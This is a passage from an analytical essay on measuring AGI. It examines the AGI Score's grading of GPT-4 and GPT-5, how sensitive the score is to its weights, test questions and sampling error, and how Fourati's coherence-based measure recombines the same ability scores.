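| History | AP marks of 5 in art history, 4 in world history; US history 5 with images, 4 without | 2 with images, 1 without | 2 |
| Arithmetic | 92.0% on GSM8K, where more than 95% earns both points | 1 | 2 |
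| Calculus | 4 in AP Calculus BC, the second course | 1 | 0 |
| Geometry | 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics | Possibly 1 | 0 |

In science, GPT-4 had only one of the two top marks needed for full credit. In history, it reached a second top mark only when it was given the exam's images. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that it couldn't perceive images, especially since the framework's history tests are meant to include them.

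The scores for calculus and geometry look too harsh. The first point in calculus is for problems from the first AP course, and a model that gets 4 out of 5 on the exam for the second course can presumably solve many of them. The argument for a higher geometry score is weaker, because the SAT covers several areas of mathematics and a candidate can reach 700 while doing badly in one of them.

None of these mismatches proves a mistake. Most of the thresholds are sufficient conditions, so a grader may award the points on other evidence, such as a top mark in European history, for which OpenAI gave no result. The graders may also have used a later version of GPT-4. OpenAI's GSM8K and WinoGrande results come from the base model, before the company trained it to follow instructions, and the prompts included worked examples. OpenAI had also put part of GSM8K's training set into GPT-4's training data,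 which may have raised the GSM8K result.

The mismatches partly cancel out. Removing the doubtful points in science, history and arithmetic would lower GPT-4's score to 24%, while adding a point each for calculus and geometry would raise it to 29%. Making all five changes would give 26%. With GPT-5's score unchanged, the rise would be between 28 and 33 points. This uncertainty is smaller than the one over images and sound.

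### Dropping one ability at a time

The equal weights are a judgment, so the rise may depend heavily on one ability. This can be tested by leaving out each ability in turn and rescaling the other nine so that full marks are again 100%. Without reasoning, for example, GPT-4 has 27 of the remaining 90 points, or 30.0%, and GPT-5 has 50 of 90, or 55.6%.

| Ability left out | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Rise in points |
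|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 57.0% | 30.0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 30.0% | 55.6% | 25.6 |
| Mathematics | 25.6% | 52.2% | 26.7 |
| Auditory processing | 30.0% | 56.7% | 26.7 |
| Reading and writing | 23.3% | 52.2% | 28.9 |
| Visual processing | 30.0% | 58.9% | 28.9 |
| Working memory | 27.8% | 58.9% | 31.1 |
| General knowledge | 21.1% | 53.3% | 32.2 |
| Memory storage | 30.0% | 63.3% | 33.3 |
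| Memory retrieval | 25.6% | 58.9% | 33.3 |
| Speed | 26.7% | 60.0% | 33.3 |

The rise stays between about 26 and 33 points, so no single ability accounts for most of it. GPT-5's own score varies more, from 52% to 63%. The claim that GPT-5 is slightly more than halfway to AGI holds in every row of the table, though only just in two.

Leaving out both visual and auditory processing reduces the rise from 30 points to 25. The drop is smaller than the 10 points these abilities contributed because removing them also removes 10 points that GPT-5 failed to earn, and rescaling makes each remaining point count for more.

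Larger changes to the weights can produce almost any rise. The total rise is a weighted average of the rises within each ability:

rise = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₀d₁₀

Here wᵢ is the weight of an ability and dᵢ is the rise within it, as a percentage of the ability's full marks. Reasoning went from 0 to 7 points out of 10, so its d is 70. The value is 60 for mathematics and auditory processing, 40 for reading and writing and for visual processing, 20 for working memory, 10 for general knowledge, and 0 for the other three abilities. Depending on the weights, the overall rise could be anywhere from 0, with all the weight on memory storage, to 70 points, with all of it on reasoning. No weighting could produce a decline, because GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability.

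### Why some sources give 58%

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter gives GPT-5 a score of 58%, as does *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which cites the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues for the figure. The current version of the Hendrycks paper gives 57% throughout, as does Khoja and Hiscott's essay of 22 October 2025. Most likely, the first version gave 58% and the researchers revised it soon after publication. GPT-4's score was 27% in both cases, so the first announced rise was 31 points.

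The scores for the ten abilities are whole numbers that add up to exactly 57, so rounding doesn't explain the one-point difference between versions. If only one credit changed, it wasn't for hallucinations, visual perception or visual reasoning, because those credits change by 2 or 4 points at a time. Many candidates remain, including working memory, induction and culture, and the current version doesn't mention the revision. Anyone who compares a later model with GPT-5 should use the same version for both.

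### Which zeros have models of late 2026 cleared?

Newer models have no official scores, but results on related tests give some idea of what has changed. Hendrycks and colleagues name the ARC-AGI tests as related to adaptation and induction. In the first two versions, a model is shown a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to discover by playing.

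Adaptation, where GPT-5 got 0 out of 1, has probably been easy for the leading models since autumn 2026. *Results*, from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for one version of Google's Gemini 4 and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored only 7.8%. These results depend partly on the harness. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the forerunner of GPT-6.2, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. But the framework's card-sorting test is much easier, so a model that can work out most of the rules of a new game should pass it even with the weaker harness.

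It is less certain whether newer models have earned the 2 points GPT-5 missed on induction, though they may have earned 1 or both. GPT-5 scored 10% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, and GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%. But GPT-5 probably lost those points on the visual puzzles, where the difficulty seems to lie in seeing the pattern. Khoja and Hiscott cite an experiment in which enlarging ARC puzzles, without changing their logic, made models do much worse. A grid of coloured squares can also be written as rows of numbers, so a model can do well on ARC-AGI-2 without the visual perception needed to earn the missing points.

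The score for long-term memory storage has probably stayed near zero. According to Forrester, GPT-6 Astra learned during the ARC-AGI-3 games with the help of a harness that improved its memory, but it lost what it had learned when the run ended. The framework tests recall in a new session, so this learning earns no points. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could provide long-term memory. They regard looking up stored documents as a workaround. A product that saves notes about its users and reads them back later would therefore raise the same question that Whisper raised in 2023, which is whether an added component counts as part of the system.

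Avoiding hallucinations is worth more points than adaptation and visual induction combined, and grading GPT-5 made the field look worse on this measure than it was. Khoja and Hiscott noted in October 2025 that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often than OpenAI's, though still more than people. If a later Claude model has brought its hallucination rate on SimpleQA below 5%, it has gained 4 points at once.

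The ARC results alone would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to between 58% and 60%. Performance on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 10% to almost 96% in about 15 months, but this can add at most 2 points to the AGI Score, because induction has a small weight and GPT-5 already had half the credit for it.

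## How test items and testing conditions change the result

The AGI Score gives credit for correct answers to certain questions, but a system can sometimes answer them without having the ability being tested. For example, one point in visual working memory is for watching a video of up to three hours and answering simple questions about it. Hendrycks and colleagues offer four sample questions about films. Lao Mein, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, asked DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, each question three times. DeepSeek hadn't seen the films and couldn't search the web.

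| Film | Question | DeepSeek's answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Avengers: Infinity War* | Was the dwarf on Nidavellir taller than Rocket Raccoon? Than Thor? | Right twice out of three |
| *Wicked* | Who took credit for levitating Nessarose? | Wrong every time |
| *Star Wars* | What was Darth Vader's midi-chlorian count, according to Ben Kenobi? | Answered for a different *Star Wars* film, then right after a clarification |
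| *The Adventures of Mark Twain* | Who is the main character of the strangely frightening scene, and what does he do with the animal? | Named Satan correctly, but got the animal wrong every time |

DeepSeek was completely right in 2 of the 12 attempts, or in 5 if the clarified *Star Wars* answers count. The check shows that reading about a famous film can sometimes replace watching it. Lao Mein's conclusion that a model with no vision could score quite well goes too far, since DeepSeek failed most of the attempts.

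The framework gives no point to a system that can't process the film, such as a text-only model. This rule doesn't exclude a system that accepts video but follows it badly and fills the gaps from memory. A grader could detect this by also asking the questions without showing the film, or by using a film too new for anyone to have written about. Hendrycks and colleagues already require a new story in their test of memory for stories.

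Many vision tests include questions that a model can answer without seeing all the images, or any of them. If a question asks for the colour of a sidewalk, a model can answer "grey" without looking, as *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) points out. *ASTERISM* (2026) examined 32,688 questions from 19 tests, most of them designed to require several images. Of these questions, 21.2% needed only one image and another 3.0% needed none. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese test, commercial models averaged 51.5% without the images, compared with about 26% for guessing.

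This shortcut seems to help strong models more than weak ones. On 300 questions from *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3% with the images and 34.7% without them. Two much smaller models scored 13.7% without the images, slightly worse than guessing. So when a new generation of models scores higher on a vision test, part of the gain can come from better use of the question's wording.

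### Old exam papers and reworded questions

Lao Mein also worries about contamination, estimating that about 30% of the framework's sample problems come from AP exams that their administrator, the College Board, made public around 2014. These exams probably appear many times in models' training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on reworded questions and similar new ones to detect memorised answers, and they usually don't give credit for success on a dataset alone. This is sensible, but rewording can change a score even when a model hasn't memorised anything.

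Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured how much rewording a problem affects models' answers. They took 500 problems from each of three tests, including GSM8K, the arithmetic test in the AGI Score. One language model reworded the problems, and a second discarded any version whose correct answer had changed. Eight open models then answered each original problem and its roughly 20 remaining new versions. In one problem, the model has to add up the thicknesses of four books on a shelf. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, solved it in the original wording. When the new version also required the intermediate steps, such as how much thinner the third book is than the second, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information.

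Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, 38.2% in all 21 wordings, and 99.2% in at least one. The 38.2% figure partly reflects the number of versions. If a model had a 95% chance of solving each version, independently of the others, it would solve all 21 versions of a problem only 0.95²¹ ≈ 34% of the time. The result for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, is more relevant to the AGI Score, which requires more than 95% for full credit in arithmetic. The model solved 94.8% of the original problems. Two more correct answers out of 500 would have taken it past the threshold, so the choice of wording could easily decide whether it gets full credit.

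Rewording also turns some wrong answers into right ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) argues that a drop in score after rewording therefore does not prove contamination. A grader could separate contamination from sensitivity to wording by rewording both old public questions and new ones written after the model's training. If the score falls much further on the old questions, the model probably remembered them.

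Rewriting a question can also introduce new flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models repaired questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but more than half of the repaired questions had new flaws. The same researchers audited twelve multiple-choice tests and found that removing badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random. The badly written questions may also have differed in subject or difficulty, so their flaws may not fully explain the larger change.

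Faulty questions can lower a system's score even when the system makes no mistakes. *ASTERISM* found that 6.0% of its questions were ambiguous or unanswerable, and that another 2.1% had a wrong answer key or a scoring error. If a perfect system lost the mark on every faulty question in a test with this fault rate, it would score about 92% and fail a 95% threshold. Faulty questions can also penalise a system for following instructions. Styles and Miller found WorkBench tasks that said "more than" when the answer key sometimes assumed "less than".

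Rewording or removing test questions tends to affect models' scores more than their rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing questions left the ranking of models largely unchanged. In *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge how urgent a medical case is, leaving out one source of questions changed some scores by up to 13.5 points, while the ranking stayed broadly stable. A stable ranking doesn't help much with the AGI Score, though, because its thresholds compare a model with a fixed number, not other models.

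### Puzzles in words, pictures and numbers

Khoja and Hiscott reported that the top models of 2025 did much better on Raven's matrices presented in words than in pictures, so it isn't obvious which ability the puzzles measure. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes putting a puzzle into words by listing the type, size and colour of each shape. The rule behind the puzzle stays the same, but the model no longer has to find the shapes in an image.

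To solve a visual puzzle, a model has to see it correctly and then reason correctly about what it saw. Leaving lucky guesses aside,

score = s × r

where s is the share of puzzles the model sees correctly and r is the share of those it then solves. A model with s = 50% and r = 90% scores 45%, and so does a model with s = 90% and r = 50%. The first needs better vision and the second needs better reasoning, but their scores on the visual puzzles are identical. A version in words gives a rough estimate of r.

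Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated perception from reasoning. A model first described each image without seeing the others, then solved the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. This raised success rates by 11 to 13 percentage points on three sets of puzzles. On Mini-ARC, a set of small coloured-grid puzzles, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 8% to 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o describe the images and LLaVA-1.5 do the reasoning on ACRE, a test of working out which objects make a board light up. Together they scored 82.5%, compared with 22% for LLaVA-1.5 alone and 93% for GPT-4o alone. This closed about 85% of the gap between the two models' scores.

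These results suggest that poor vision caused most of the failures, at least in these older models. They probably overstate the effect somewhat, because choosing which features to describe, such as shape and colour, is already part of finding the rule. Wang and colleagues had each image described separately so that no description could compare two images, but they did tell the model which kinds of features to look for.

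People may find Raven's-type puzzles harder in words than in pictures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives an average human score of 81% on the picture version, but nine people who tried puzzles of the same type in text averaged only 43%. The comparison is rough because the two sets contained different puzzles and the text group was tiny. The difference could still affect the AGI Score, which converts a model's results on both versions into percentiles of a human population. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether that population saw pictures or words. If it saw pictures, a model tested in words is compared with people who may have had an easier task.

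The enlarged ARC puzzles that Khoja and Hiscott cite as further evidence of poor perception were written as rows of digits, not shown as pictures. They come from *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (December 2024), in which anokas tested OpenAI's o1-mini. Duplicating every row and column makes a grid four times as large but leaves the rule unchanged. Of 57 puzzles that o1-mini had solved before, it solved 39 again at normal size, but only 8 of those 39 when they were enlarged. Chance explains part of the drop, since o1-mini also failed some puzzles when it simply repeated them, but it failed about a third on repetition and four fifths on enlargement. anokas also notes that people find large grids no harder than small ones. The experiment therefore tests something closer to keeping track of long rows of digits than to eyesight, though this is still a different ability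 from finding a rule.

The best format can also differ from test to test. Descriptions in words helped with Raven's matrices, but in a single trial reported in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed an ARC-AGI-3 level when given raw numbers and solved it when given images.

Leading models have since overcome much of this difficulty. ARC Prize lists several that score 98.5% on the original ARC puzzles. Mensa Norway's test uses puzzles similar to Raven's, and Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-5.4 Pro that works from the images tied for first place on it in April 2026. The test is freely available online, so the model may have memorized some answers.

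A system with weak vision loses points under several headings of the AGI Score. At least 15 of the 100 points require it to understand images: 7 in visual processing, 4 in visual working memory, 2 in cross-modal working memory and 2 in the picture version of Raven's matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tests combine abilities. An improvement in vision can therefore look like progress in perception, memory and reasoning at once.

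### Should memory tests allow tools?

Current models don't change their weights after training, so when a memory test continues in a new session without tools, they can't use anything they learned in the first. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero because of this setup, and any other model with fixed weights would too.

Hendrycks and colleagues ban tools so that "capability contortions", such as relying on a long context window, can't hide a missing ability. They add that long contexts are expensive. They argue that web search hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it already knows, and it has no memory of its own experience that it can update.

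The framework is less strict about other workarounds. GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, which lets it reason step by step before answering. This, too, uses a strength to make up for a weakness, since the model can't reliably solve the problems without writing out intermediate steps. It also takes extra computing, and if that rules out long contexts, it should arguably rule out written reasoning as well. The framework also allows web search for questions about current affairs, and it has no general rule for telling a workaround from a real ability.

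The rules of a closed-book exam might help decide which aids to allow an AI system during a test. A candidate can write out the working but can't bring notes or a phone, so step-by-step reasoning would be allowed and web search wouldn't. However, this rule assumes a clear boundary between the candidate and the notes. A system made of several models and a shared store of records might remember well as a whole, even if none of its parts could alone.

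Banning tools is reasonable for a cognitive profile, which should show where a model is weak. The ban is harder to defend for the total score, which people read as a measure of what the whole system can do. Graders could publish results with and without tools. For GPT-5, tools could add at most 10 points for memory storage and 4 for avoiding hallucinations, where the framework also bans search. All 14 points would raise its total only to 71%.

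A system using tools might not earn all of these points. In one sample task, a user tells the system that they now weigh 160 pounds, not 155, and a week's worth of interactions later asks it to calculate their body mass index. A system that relies on saved notes has to find the newer figure without a reminder. Other tasks require it to recognise a face or a voice after 48 hours' worth of other experience. If workarounds do fail over longer periods, harder tasks of this kind would show this without a ban on tools. The best argument for the ban is that a test lasting months is slow and expensive, while switching off the tools reveals the gap at once.

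### How much luck there is at a threshold

Even a test with perfect questions contains only a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. Suppose a system can answer a share p of all such questions, and the test contains n of them, drawn at random. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the test result and p, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a system answers 85% of 100 items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points. With 1,000 items, it falls to 1.1 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

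The error matters most near a threshold. If the threshold is 85%, these are the approximate chances of passing:

| Share of all questions the system can answer | Chance of passing with 100 items | Chance of passing with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 83% | 30% | 5% |
| 85% | 50% | 50% |
| 87% | 72% | 97% |
| 90% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A system whose true score is exactly at the threshold passes about half the time, however long the test is. A 100-item test also often misclassifies systems a few points above or below the threshold, but using a longer test reduces these errors.

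Requiring a system to pass several tests at once makes a threshold stricter than the stated percentage suggests. A system earns the 2 points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80% on each of five tests. If errors on the five tests are independent, a system whose true accuracy is exactly 80% on each will pass all five about 3% of the time. With 100 items per test, it would need a true accuracy of about 84% to have a 50% chance of passing all five.

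The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which they often aren't. According to Styles and Miller, WorkBench's 690 tasks come from templates, with ten tasks from each. For a system that completes 85% of the tasks, the formula gives an error of 1.4 points. But if a system that fails one task from a template also fails the other nine, the test effectively has only 69 items, and the error is 4.3 points.

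Sampling error affects rankings too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the results of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. They drew 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks each and ranked the models on every sample. The two models that tied for first on the full test, with 79.2%, came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the next model came first in 26.4%. Using samples smaller than the full test makes the ranking look somewhat less stable than it is, but Xu and colleagues still put 13 models in a leading group that the test can't reliably separate.

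When many models have similar scores, the top one has probably had some luck with the tasks, so its score is likely too high. Xu and colleagues estimate the excess on SWE-bench Verified at 0.9 points. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

Rankings are more reliable when the gaps between scores are wider. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a materials-science test, GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of 10,000 resamples. On *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of 899 questions, the same model led in 94% of samples that used only half the questions, although the test couldn't separate models less than about 2 points apart. Successive model generations often differ by much more than 2 points, so sampling error is less likely to change which one scores higher than whether the newer one crosses a particular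 threshold.

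## The same results combined differently: the coherence measure

The AGI Score is a plain average of ability scores, so full marks in mathematics can make up for a zero in memory, an effect decision theorists call compensation. Fares Fourati, of the Saudi university KAUST, argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, first posted in October 2025, that a system with such a gap isn't general, however high its average. Fourati's measure uses the same ability scores, published by Hendrycks and colleagues, but combines them differently.

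### A family of averages

The plain average belongs to a family called generalized means. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the mean with exponent p is

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches as p nears 0. That value is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/x₁, 1/x₂ and so on. The lower p is, the more a low score pulls the result down.

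To show the effect, the table compares the language-school candidate from earlier, who got marks of 80, 90, 70 and 40, with one who got 70 in everything and one who can't speak the language at all.

| Mean | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 80, 90, 70, 40 | 80, 90, 70, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 70 | 67 | 0 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 70 | 64 | 0 |

If all the marks are equal, the combined score is the same at every p. If they are moderately uneven, the score drops by a few points as p falls. If any mark is zero, the score becomes zero once p reaches 0.

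As p falls further, the mean approaches the lowest score. Fourati and *VAHBench* (2026), a test of systems that make long videos, both reject using the lowest score as the total because improvements outside the weakest area would not change it.

### The area under the curve

Instead of picking one p, Fourati calculates M_p for every p from −1 to 1, draws the results as a curve and takes the average height:

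coherence score = ½ × (area under M_p from p = −1 to p = 1)

A system with the same score in every ability has a flat curve, so its coherence score equals its plain average. If its scores are uneven, the curve drops towards the left, which lowers the coherence score.

Raising a score of zero to a negative exponent would mean dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with 0.000001 and describes this value as a minimal detectable competence. The published results match a floor of one millionth of full marks.

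### GPT-4 and GPT-5 recombined

The first four rows below apply the formula to the current ability scores, with zeros left as zeros. The last row gives the totals from *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which used the earlier 58% for GPT-5.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 27% | 57% | 30 |
| p = 0.5 | 15% | 49% | 34 |
| p = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| p = −1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
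| Coherence score | 7% | 24% | 17 |

Both models score zero at p = 0 because neither earned any credit for long-term memory storage. GPT-4 also has zeros in reasoning, vision and hearing. With the current 57% profile, GPT-5's coherence score is about 23%, 16 points above GPT-4's.

On the coherence measure, the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is therefore a little over half of the published 30 points, but the ratio between their scores grows from about two on the plain average to more than three. GPT-4 had four zeros and GPT-5 has one, and the coherence score rewards filling such gaps.

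A stricter average does not always shrink the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is 34 points at p = 0.5. The coherence score is lower mainly because half of its range is below p = 0, where both models score almost nothing. If the range ran only from 0 to 1, GPT-4 would score about 14% and GPT-5 about 45%, a rise of 31 points.

As with the weights, no choice of p would put GPT-4 ahead, but the size of the gap depends on the formula.

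### One point of memory

Suppose a later version of GPT-5 earned 1 of the 10 points for memory storage and was otherwise unchanged. Its score for that ability would rise from 0% to 10%.

| Measure | GPT-5 | With 10% for memory storage | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 57% | 58% | 1 |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 54% | 5 |
| p = 0 | 0% | 49% | 49 |
| p = −1 | 0% | 37% | 37 |
| Coherence score | 23% | 48% | 25 |

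This single point raises the coherence score more than all the differences between GPT-4 and GPT-5 do. The next step, from 10% to 20%, adds only about 4 points. Fourati simulates a larger improvement, to 30% in memory storage, and presents the jump in the score as a merit of the measure because it shows that modest progress on the weakest ability can matter most. By the same formula, the simulated system would have a coherence score of about 54%, with an AGI Score of 60%.

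It's hard to believe that the first 10% of the memory score is worth six times as much as the second 10%. Some extra credit for the first 10% is reasonable, because a model that remembers a little from one day to the next is useful in ways that a model with no memory isn't.

The jump is also a practical problem, because it makes the coherence score depend on the memory credits, which graders award mostly by judgment. A lenient grader who gave GPT-5 one point for a saved-notes feature would raise its AGI Score from 57% to 58% but double its coherence score.

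Replacing a zero score with one millionth also affects the result. At p = 0, the formula multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The tenth root of one millionth is about a quarter, so GPT-5's zero for memory cuts its result to about a quarter of what the other nine scores would give, instead of to zero. This is why Fourati's table gives GPT-5 16% at p = 0, although the accompanying text says that both models collapse to near zero.

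*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces zeros with one billionth. That floor would give GPT-5 about 8% at p = 0. The effect on the coherence score looks like this:

| Value used for a zero | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero (counted as 0% for p ≤ 0) | 7% | 22% | 15 |
| One millionth | 7% | 23% | 16 |
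| 1% | 12% | 36% | 24 |

A floor of 1% isn't obviously worse than a floor of one millionth. The AGI Score awards only whole points, so a system that scores zero could have a true ability of 1% or 5%, and the published scores don't show which.

### Zeros inside the abilities

Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability, which lowers the scores further. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19%, and its 40% for vision and 60% for hearing fall almost to zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence.

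This step is less convincing than using the geometric mean across abilities. The fall in reasoning comes almost entirely from adaptation, a card-sorting task worth a single point, on which GPT-5 scored zero. If a newer model earns that point, as the leading ones probably would, its reasoning score rises from 19% to 76% on the same formula. Hearing falls because GPT-5 scored zero for speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgment. Someone with no sense of rhythm can still follow a conversation, so a zero for rhythm shouldn't cancel good speech recognition.

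### Agreement with other tests

Fourati also supports the coherence scores by comparing them with results on two difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-2, and the more expensive Pro version scored 18%. Both results are closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to its 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its coherence score of 7%.

The agreement was probably a coincidence. A percentage on a reasoning test has no fixed relation to a percentage of human abilities, and two matches are very little evidence. Later results weaken the comparison further. GPT-6.2 scores almost 96% on ARC-AGI-2. If it still has no long-term memory of its own, its coherence score is at most about 38%, the score of a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage. The two scores would then be at least 57 points apart.

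A later version of the paper, published at an AAAI 2026 workshop, adds a different kind of check that combines the results of four 2025 models on 17 public benchmarks. None of the results is zero, so the choice of floor no longer matters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averages 72% and has a coherence score of 67%.

The order of two other models changes, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher plain average than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2% against 56.5%, but a lower coherence score, 37% against about 40%. GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2%, and the measure should expose that sort of weakness. But both models also scored very low on a set of very hard contest problems, with 1.0% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for Claude. At p = −1, this 0.6-point difference affects the coherence score more than the 33-point difference on the screen test. Low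 percentages can easily shift by that much through luck, so the strict end of the range can magnify noise.

### When one ability can replace another

The choice between averages should depend on what people want the system to do. Suppose a system succeeds at the reasoning part of a job 90% of the time and at the memory part 10% of the time, independently of each other. The plain average is 50%, but the system succeeds at the whole job only 9% of the time if the job needs both parts, and 91% of the time if either part is enough because the system can work out whatever it has forgotten.

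Real work includes both kinds of job. A model that can search a long document again doesn't need to memorise it, but a model that takes over a project for six months needs to retain its decisions from the second week. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the similar point that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains could be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

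Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, accepts a weighted sum as a description of results but not as a guide to uses with a strict requirement. If a law firm can't tolerate invented citations, a high mathematics score doesn't make up for them. This supports a strict rule for citations, but it doesn't show that all ten abilities are equally indispensable. A firm that works entirely in writing, for example, doesn't need a system that can judge musical notes.

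Fourati's argument that general intelligence needs all ten abilities rests largely on human psychology. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and limited working memory or slow processing can hold back reasoning. But a correlation doesn't show that one ability depends on another. A person who can no longer form lasting memories may still reason and talk normally but need a lot of help with daily life. It would be odd to describe that person's general intelligence as zero, or to ignore the disability because their vocabulary is excellent.

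The human pattern may not apply to AI systems either. Reynolds cites a study of 591 models in which scores on 12 tests tended to rise together, but also a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which a single common factor explained 92% of the variation between models in 2023–2024 and only 64% after reasoning models arrived. If the correlation between abilities can weaken that quickly, strength in one ability is weaker evidence of strength in the others. That is a good reason to look for gaps, but it doesn't establish how much a gap should lower the score.

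What counts as part of the system also matters more under a strict average. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* uses the example of the tines, creatures in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Each tine is about as clever as a wolf, but a group of four or five thinks like a person. Testing a single tine would reveal severe gaps that the pack doesn't have, and a strict average would magnify the effect of that mistake on the score.

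### Is p less arbitrary than the weights?

Averaging over many values of p avoids relying on a single one, and the curve improves on a single total by showing how far the result depends on compensation. But the formula still gives each ability a weight of one tenth, and it adds three choices: the range of p, the replacement for zero, and the equal weight given to every p in the range. Depending on the first two alone, the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 can be anywhere from 15 to 31 points, as the figures above show.

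A lower p also changes the weights without saying so. The effect of a small improvement in ability i is

(1/n) × (M_p / xᵢ)^(1−p)

With p = 1, a small gain in any ability raises the overall score by 1/n of that gain. With a lower p, the effect depends on the system's profile. GPT-5 scores 90% on knowledge and 30% on speed, so a small gain in speed counts the same as one in knowledge at p = 1, three times as much at p = 0, and nine times as much at p = −1, ratios that few people who agree that balance matters would have chosen.

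The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, ran into the same difficulty. In 2010 its designers replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean. They explained in NYU DRI's *what the new hdi tells us about africa* that the three components are imperfect substitutes, and that people gain more from improving whichever they have least of. Ravallion, in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected that the new index gave much less implicit weight to long life in poor countries than in rich ones, and that most users probably wouldn't notice. In a geometric mean, a longer life adds less to the total when schooling and income are low. The designers had also changed the upper and lower limits of the scales, but Ravallion showed in VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* that the new limits alone didn't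 cause the large fall in the value of longevity, which came from the switch to the geometric mean.

Any average also assumes that the scores are comparable. Reynolds points out that putting two tests on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make an increase of 0.05 the same amount of improvement on both. A geometric mean needs a meaningful zero as well, because it works with ratios. Going from 10% to 20% counts as doubling the ability, and nothing in the AGI Score's thresholds supports that reading.

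### The profile as an answer

Hendrycks and colleagues concede the main objection. They provide the total for convenience and recommend publishing the profile with it.

A profile shows GPT-5's zero for memory storage directly, without requiring a p or a floor, and readers can use it to calculate whichever average they prefer. Fourati partly agrees, writing that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommending that developers publish the plain average and the coherence score together. A large gap between the two is a useful warning that a system has a serious weakness, but readers still need the profile to identify it.

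Comparing profiles doesn't always produce a ranking. A hypothetical system that scores 25% on every ability would be worse than GPT-5 at nine of the ten, but it would have a higher coherence score, 25% against about 23%, because it has some long-term memory. Most users would surely choose GPT-5, except for work that requires remembering earlier sessions. They can make that choice from the profiles, but only if they know which abilities their work needs.

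## Levels and profiles: Google DeepMind's two frameworks

Google DeepMind researchers produced a framework based on levels in 2023 and one based on profiles in 2026. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both. Both frameworks grade a system by where it ranks among people, so the grade depends on who those people are and which tasks they do.

### Levels set by skilled adults

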